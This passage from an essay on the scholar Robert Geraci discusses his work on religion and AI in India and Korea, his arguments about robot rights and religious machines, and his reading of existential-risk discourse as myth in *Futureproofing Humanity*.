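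Thomas later wrote his own book from fieldwork in Bangalore, *Science and Religion in India* (2022). Anderson (2023), reviewing the book, says it can be read as an account of Indian scientists in state-funded institutes, although Thomas meant it as a case study of science in general. Thomas's aim is more ambitious than Geraci's and requires comparable fieldwork elsewhere. Geraci has said he would be equally interested in an Indian ethnographer's view of American scientists.

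### The sari project

Geraci returned to Bangalore from December 2018 to May 2019, this time as a visiting scholar at the National Institute of Advanced Studies. His project was titled "Crafting Culture: Community, Religion, and Handcraft Technologies". According to Manhattan College, he studied how Indians with ties to more than one country identify with Indian culture by making, selling, trading and discussing handwoven saris. The project extended his usual question about meaning and machines to the handloom, a much older technology.

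His Manhattan profile mentions a book on the subject written with his wife. Knox College's later list of his publications includes no such book, although his profile there lists handloom weaving as a research subject. The book that followed his second stay was about AI.

### Two views of time

Geraci had already compared American and Indian hopes for technology in "A Tale of Two Futures", a 2016 article in the journal *Social Compass*. It begins by describing how Christian theologians fitted technical progress into a history that runs in one direction, towards a final conflict and the perfect city of the New Jerusalem. Geraci argues, as before, that American enthusiasts for the Singularity inherited this view of history. He adds that promises of salvation through technology can draw equally well on Hindu views of time.

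Hindu texts commonly describe a repeating cycle of four ages, each worse than the last. In this cycle, people now live in the fourth age, the Kali Yuga, after which the world is renewed. Someone who thinks this way can look forward to advanced technology as the recovery of something lost. This view fits the nationalist claim about ancient machines much better than it fits Kurzweil's account of history, in which nothing like the Singularity has happened before.

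This comparison could strengthen Geraci's argument that Apocalyptic AI has Christian roots. If engineers with similar training but a different religious background expect a different future, training alone does not explain the expectation. But Geraci has no matching survey of comparable groups that would show a difference. Most of the Indian scientists he met rejected mind uploading, and many people at Carnegie Mellon had never discussed it, so working scientists in both countries may be sceptical for the same reasons. The comparison is more useful for showing that hopes about machines can take more than one religious form.

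Geraci and Stephen Kaplan, who has written on consciousness in Indian philosophy, give further examples in "Hinduism and Artificial Intelligence" (2024), a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter considers robots in puja, the worship of gods, and in darshan, in which a worshipper and a deity see each other. Darshan raises the question of whether a god can be present in a machine and look back at the worshipper, which Moravec does not address in his books.

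In AI and Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*, a review of the whole volume, Mayuri Patankar highlights a case from Nepal. Some priests there believe that people in the Kali Yuga can no longer perform rituals properly, but that robots might. Some Nepali Hindus also imagine Kalki, the god Vishnu's final incarnation, arriving as an artificial being to renew the world. Patankar writes as if the chapter itself proposed that a deity might reincarnate as an AI, but Geraci and Kaplan are reporting a belief, with the anthropologist Holly Walters as their source. In this story, the machine saves the world by performing a ritual correctly, without anyone having to leave their body.

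The chapter also discusses how Hindu philosophers distinguish body, mind and consciousness. In Advaita Vedanta, an influential Hindu school, the mind belongs to the material world and consciousness does not. A follower could therefore accept that a computer might copy someone's mind perfectly but deny that this would save the person. Moravec's argument that a person is a pattern in the brain does not include this distinction, so Geraci can draw on the Indian material for a philosophical alternative as well as a cultural one.

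### *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*

In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci examines what Indians have done with American ideas about AI. Manhattan College dates the book 2021, but Knox College dates it 2022. Oxford Scholarship Online, the publisher's e-book service, also dates the chapters 2022.

Geraci argues that Apocalyptic AI has gained some acceptance in India, but that Indian scientists and futurists have revised it. The chapter *Waiting for the End of the World* connects technology and views of history with the struggle for independence, and *Bearers of the Apocalypse* covers robots and India's digital future. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, the book shows how traditional Hindu values can add to the global perspective on AI, and suggests that other visions should temper the apocalyptic one so that technology advances human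 flourishing. Geraci thus recommends what people should want, whereas his work on Moravec and Kurzweil only described what people believe.

He has explained the recommendation in interviews. In AI and Faith's *#WhoWeAre Wednesday*, he says that consumerism, shareholder growth, economic efficiency and fear of other countries now direct AI, together with a belief that technology determines its own future. He grants that these values have some merit in economic development but thinks they cannot ensure good results. He wants governments and companies to consider religious and cultural values too, and to take into account the harm from mining, manufacturing and climate change.

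In AI and Faith's *Exploring Technology, Faith, and the Future*, Geraci starts from the Hebrew Bible's concern for widows and orphans, which he takes as an instruction to put the weakest people first. He wants governments to subsidize tools that serve the public good and penalize harmful ones. If the rules come only from Silicon Valley, he says, they will favour efficiency, profit and mind uploading. He thinks people who disagree about living forever as a robot can set that aside and work on "the things that we're pretty sure we all want".

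This is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, and Geraci has since pursued the subject with colleagues in Korea. But values everyone accepts are usually too general to settle a dispute. Two governments that both want to protect the weak can still disagree about whether an AI system does so if it replaces clerks but makes medicine cheaper. During Geraci's fieldwork at the Indian Institute of Science, people described a Hindu festival as everybody's culture, and he and Thomas concluded that the description favoured the majority's religion. A list of shared values for AI could also favour the majority, depending on who writes it.

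## Editing, AI ethics and existential risk since 2020

Since 2020 Geraci has worked increasingly on what people should want from AI, a question he had mostly kept out of his studies of Moravec, Kurzweil and online games. He first took it up at length in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*. His later projects cover Korean theology, international policy, the possible rights of robots and existential risk. In a summer 2026 episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, he said that while writing his book on existential risk he "turned into this moral philosopher" he had never been in his earlier scholarship.

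### Korea, the G20 and AI and Faith

South Korea's National Research Foundation funded three projects led by the Korean scholar Yong Sup Song, with Geraci as a collaborator. Knox College lists the first, from 2020–21, as "Marginalization and Transcendence in Minjung Theology and Transhumanism". Minjung theology is a Christian movement that arose in South Korea in the 1970s and reads the Bible from the perspective of the poor and oppressed. The comparison is useful because both movements promise release from suffering, though Minjung theologians expect it to come through the struggles of ordinary people and Moravec expected it to come from engineers.

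The second project, in 2022, was about what Korean cultural theology could contribute to AI that serves human capability. The third, from 2022 to 2024, dealt with artificial moral agents (machines that make moral decisions) and with the role of a faith community. Song and Geraci have also written an article on cultural theology and social robots, which the journal *Religion* has yet to publish. In 2023 the American Academy of Religion gave Geraci a collaborative grant for "Cross-cultural Religious Values and the Development of Ethical AI". That year he was also a finalist for a Rousseau Institute prize on a social contract for the twenty-first century.

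Geraci has also tried to bring such values into public policy. He told AI and Faith that he worked on international policy with the science and technology working group of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups' proposals to the governments of the G20, a group of major economies. He said this work led to guidance intended for G20 countries and others. The forum's profile of him, *Robert M Geraci, PhD*, lists his books and awards but no policy that a government adopted.

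David Brenner, who was starting AI and Faith, met Geraci through Academia.edu and invited him to become a "Founding Expert". Geraci later joined its research team, and AI and Faith now lists him as a research fellow who joined in June 2021. He told the group that the two most pressing problems seemed to him to be how to get more people talking about the values and stories already built into thinking about AI, and how to turn that talk into a commitment to a more just future. He added that most of the people he had met in AI wanted to make the world better.

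He is also editing the *Edward Elgar Handbook of Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, which Knox College lists as forthcoming. He has often written for *Zygon*, but its masthead does not list him on the publication board or the editorial advisory board (Zygon, 2025).

### *Religion among Robots*

In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) asks how people would recognize a machine with human-level intelligence and how they ought to treat it. He first presented the argument at Kyung Hee University in South Korea in May 2023, with support from the Korean foundation. He writes that such machines may never exist and were still far off in 2023. He quotes the novelist Neil Gaiman's remark that ChatGPT gives people "information-shaped sentences", which referred to the ChatGPT of 2023 and is a poor guide to later models.

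Geraci argues that religion helps people understand their lives and the world, and that a machine with human intellect, free will and emotions would need similar help and would probably turn to religion for it. It might ask to join a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish public prayer requires, or to receive Communion. He thinks people will take such requests as a sign that a machine has become their equal.

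Programmed behaviour does not count. Mindar, a robot at the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto, tells visitors that it is closer to Buddhahood than they are because it has no attachments, but people wrote those words. Jackson and colleagues found in 2023 that people considered robot preachers, including Mindar, less credible than human ones. Geraci criticizes parts of the study but accepts that today's robots are not ready for religious life. He cares about whether robots could ever become credible, which no experiment with present machines can settle.

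Geraci draws on the history of religious studies to consider how people should treat intelligent machines. Chidester found that European colonizers in southern Africa acknowledged the religion of the Khoikhoi in times of relative peace, but when the colonizers wanted land, they called the Khoikhoi savages and said they had no religion. Geraci fears that something similar could happen with machines, because whoever defines consciousness or religion can use the definition to justify control. He writes that if people come to believe that machines are conscious at a human level, it would be unconscionable to deny them independence, legal rights and dignity. He also opposes pressing robots to convert, and warns that even studying their religion could become a means of control, as the study of local religions did under colonial rule.

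This history is also a reason to doubt his own test. The colonizers accepted people as fully human only if they had religion in a form the colonizers were willing to recognize. Geraci calls religious interest "a necessary part" of the behaviour that would convince people a machine is conscious, so a conscious machine with no such interest would fail, although many people have none either. Geraci could answer that he is only predicting how people will judge machines. He also counts secular activities when they take on religious significance, but this again makes his definition of religion too broad to be much of a test.

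Machines that aren't conscious could also pass the test. A language model learns from human writing, which includes prayers and stories of conversion, so it might generate a request for baptism without wanting anything. Geraci excludes robots that follow a script, but he doesn't explain how to tell learned imitation from a sincere request. Evidence about whether a machine can suffer would be a better guide to how it should be treated than its statements about religion.

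### Robots and rights at Knox

River Cities' Reader (2025) announced "Rights for Robots", a public discussion that Geraci organized at the Orpheum Theatre in Galesburg on 7 October 2025. He asked whether it would be right to refuse rights to machines that people could no longer distinguish from humans, and said that nobody should want to repeat the history of slavery. He also acknowledged that it is hard to argue for machines' rights while some humans lack the same rights. In a radio interview before the event, WGIL's *Robot Rights* (2025), he addressed listeners who thought the subject was crazy. According to the station's summary, today's machines are not conscious, but the debate makes people think again about human rights.

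The main speaker, David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University, did not base his case on consciousness. According to Knox College, he gave the example of corporations, which feel nothing but have legal rights because people needed to fit them into the legal system. He warned that if the law puts machines in the wrong category, companies could use their chatbots to avoid liability.

Gunkel's approach avoids the main difficulty in Geraci's essay, since a court could give a machine legal standing without deciding whether it was conscious or religious. But corporations have rights for the convenience of people, so comparing machines to them does little to establish what anyone would owe to the machine itself. Thomas Bell, a political scientist at Knox, doubted that robots should have the intrinsic rights that people usually attribute to humans. He thought it would be nearly impossible to persuade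 most people that they should, but he found Gunkel's emphasis on relationships more promising.

A series called "Robots, Rights, and Rites" hosted Gabriele Trovato of Japan's Shibaura Institute of Technology, who builds what he calls theomorphic robots, machines whose form suggests something sacred. WGIL's *Theomorphic robots* describes SanTO, his Catholic robot for prayer and reflection, and ClémenCE, which offers customized prayers. The public could try ClémenCE at Ascent Church in Galesburg on 7 February 2026. Trovato and Geraci also discussed the charge of idolatry and possible uses for such robots in hospital chapels and in easing loneliness among old people.

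AI and Faith's *Robots in the Pulpit* credits Geraci with gathering three other examples: a robot in India that worships Ganesha, a Protestant one in Germany that gives blessings, and a Catholic one in Poland that delivers sermons. All three perform tasks that people chose. They are evidence that some religious communities will accept robots, which is only a small part of what he predicts in the essay.

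### *Futureproofing Humanity*

Geraci developed his recommendations most fully in *Futureproofing Humanity* (Geraci, 2026), a book for general readers. It examines the belief that technology can save humans from extinction. He self-published the 254-page book on 27 January 2026.

The book grew out of a course of the same name. In the technology industry, a future-proof product keeps working and still suits the world around it. Telegrams, for example, stopped suiting the world around them. Geraci applied the idea to humanity and taught units on genetic engineering, on robotics and AI, and on spaceflight. While writing the book, he realized how closely urban design was connected to these three technologies and added it as a fourth.

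Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that people had little reason to think collectively about human extinction until fairly recently. By the 1950s nuclear weapons had made the possibility obvious. Later concerns included climate change, engineered viruses and AI, along with asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose past effects appear in the geological record. In his account, twenty-first-century futurists respond to these dangers by calling for extraordinary investment in technology. Geraci reads their talk of existential risk as a story of salvation because they promise much more than survival, hoping that people will become immortal and travel to distant stars.

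The four technologies fit the pattern he found in Moravec and Kurzweil quite well. Genetic engineering and AI would provide new bodies and minds, while urban design and spaceflight would provide new places to live. Unlike in their story, however, the ending is not guaranteed, because humanity may die out first. This makes the newer story less like Revelation and more like the biblical story of Jonah, in which a city hears a warning, changes its ways and escapes destruction. Such a warning can be useful even if the person giving it also promises too much.

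The theologian Ilia Delio, who hosts the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, describes the book in an endorsement as part intellectual history, part cultural critique and part fiction. One subject is Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who believed that humanity's "Common Task" was to resurrect its ancestors through science. He expected the resurrected to settle other planets, already combining two of the hopes that Geraci discusses. The book also covers cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Robert Ettinger, who proposed it in the 1960s, thought that religious people would share his long view of human history. Geraci said on the podcast that transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s preferred to mock religion, and that this impoverished their own project.

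By calling existential risk a myth, Geraci means that it is one of the stories people tell to make sense of a complicated world, not that the dangers are imaginary. He considers the idea that science is a neutral judge another such story. These stories can have large effects. He ranks the religion of AI "among the major drivers of 21st-century culture" in an endorsement for *Artificial Religion* (2026), by the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh. He objects that the story people now tell collectively, through their machines, governments and economies, is violent. He wants to replace it with a "responsible myth", committed to a shared civilization that might one day include posthumans.

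His model is the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a poem from ancient Mesopotamia in which Gilgamesh, king of the city of Uruk, loses his friend Enkidu, searches for a way to escape death and fails. Geraci thinks the poem glorifies civilization as the thing that really matters, and he adds that people are still learning how to do it well. This theme interests him more than the search to escape death, which many readers concentrate on and which is an obvious parallel to mind uploading.

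The ending supports him. Gilgamesh comes home without eternal life and shows a companion the walls of Uruk, which will outlast him. But the poem also describes the harm civilization can do. Gilgamesh oppresses his own people at the start, and he and Enkidu later kill the guardian of a cedar forest and cut down its trees. A responsible myth would have to include those episodes too.

Geraci's proposal offers a way to compare projects by whom they protect. An asteroid detection system protects everyone, while a colony on Mars would at first protect only the people who could get there. It is less helpful for deciding which danger to address first, because that depends on how likely each danger is and how much people can do about it.

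### Stories and actual dangers

Geraci's reading of existential risk as myth cannot show that any particular warning is wrong, because a danger can be real whatever story people tell about it. An asteroid's path, for example, does not depend on whether the astronomers tracking it hope to live forever. Geraci accepts this point for asteroids and supervolcanoes, and he regards climate change as a serious problem.

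*The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is a good test of the distinction. Ord argues that humanity should take existential risks very seriously because so much depends on its survival. *Book Review*, an essay on the book, notes that the sun will last another five billion years and that the galaxy could support quintillions of people. Geraci studies hopes like this future among the stars, so his analysis applies to this part of the case. It is much weaker against the simpler reason for preventing extinction, which is that extinction would kill everyone now alive.

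Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, direct a similar criticism at the academic study of existential risk. They say a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field. It defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value and depends on transhumanism, utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the most well-being) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now). Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not hold these values, and that the approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks. They want a better method for studying the dangers, so their argument is easier to turn into research than Geraci's call for a new myth. They also identify where a story can do real damage, in deciding what counts as a catastrophe and who gets to choose the response.

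For comparison, the editorial in Zygon says that Halvor Kvandal and Gabriel Levy have studied the story of a "Green Apocalypse" told by the environmental protest movement Extinction Rebellion. They argue that the story can work as a kind of simulation that lets activists experience the end of the world virtually. Climate change is still real, and scientists measure it independently of the story.

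### His views on AI in 2026

Geraci gave his most recent views on AI in the two Hunger for Wholeness episodes from summer 2026. He said he was "on the fence" about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, and was not convinced it was coming. He was even more doubtful about superabundance, the idea that such machines will make everyone rich. If both arrive, he expects superintelligence to come first, because people "haven't figured out how to share very well".

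This doubt goes back more than twenty years, to his first reading of Moravec. Geraci was less surprised by the idea of uploaded minds than by Moravec's suggestion that robots would do the work and everyone would own shares in the companies that made them. He couldn't see why the inventor of such a robot would give the shares away. He has the same reaction to Elon Musk's claim that nobody needs to save for retirement. If everyone is going to receive a share, he said, that could start now. His argument is a reason not to rely on the owners' generosity, but it does not rule out governments taxing the wealth and distributing it.

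Geraci wants governments to do that kind of work, and says that he likes political regulation. In support, he said that Adam Smith had predicted inequality and concluded that government would have to redistribute wealth. Smith did write that great property brings great inequality, and he thought it reasonable for the rich to pay more than a proportional share of tax, but he proposed no general redistribution.

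Geraci is not hostile to the technology itself. He thinks humanity will need much better science and engineering to survive, and that people will have to invent solutions to some of the problems they have made, including climate change. He also suggested that AI could let people who share no language learn together, in something like a worldwide public library. Speaking beside two chief executives, he said that a company that builds AI only to make money is "a stupid and terrible company". He contrasted it with a firm that builds bridges, which may also make a lot of money but leaves people with a way across the river.

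His greatest worry is how pay affects people who already have good values. He imagines someone raised to put the community first who is offered $400,000 a year by a technology company that does not share that outlook. He said too many people would take the job. He doesn't think the problem is especially Western, and cites the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan, who described people in China clearing forests despite traditions that should have discouraged it.

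If he is right, much of his work since 2020 faces a serious difficulty. The Korean projects, the grant on religious values and his part in AI and Faith all aim to identify better values for AI, but he now doubts that people will act on such values when they are paid not to. He called this a wall he keeps running into. Regulation is the most promising answer among his proposals, because a law applies to people whatever they earn. But he also said that governments are not necessarily working for their people at present.

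Geraci sees one encouraging change among his students. Twenty years ago, when he asked whether they would want a safe, affordable phone implanted in their bodies, all of them did. Now they refuse, partly because they don't trust the people who would control it. The evidence is only his recollection, but such distrust among the public could help produce the regulation he wants.
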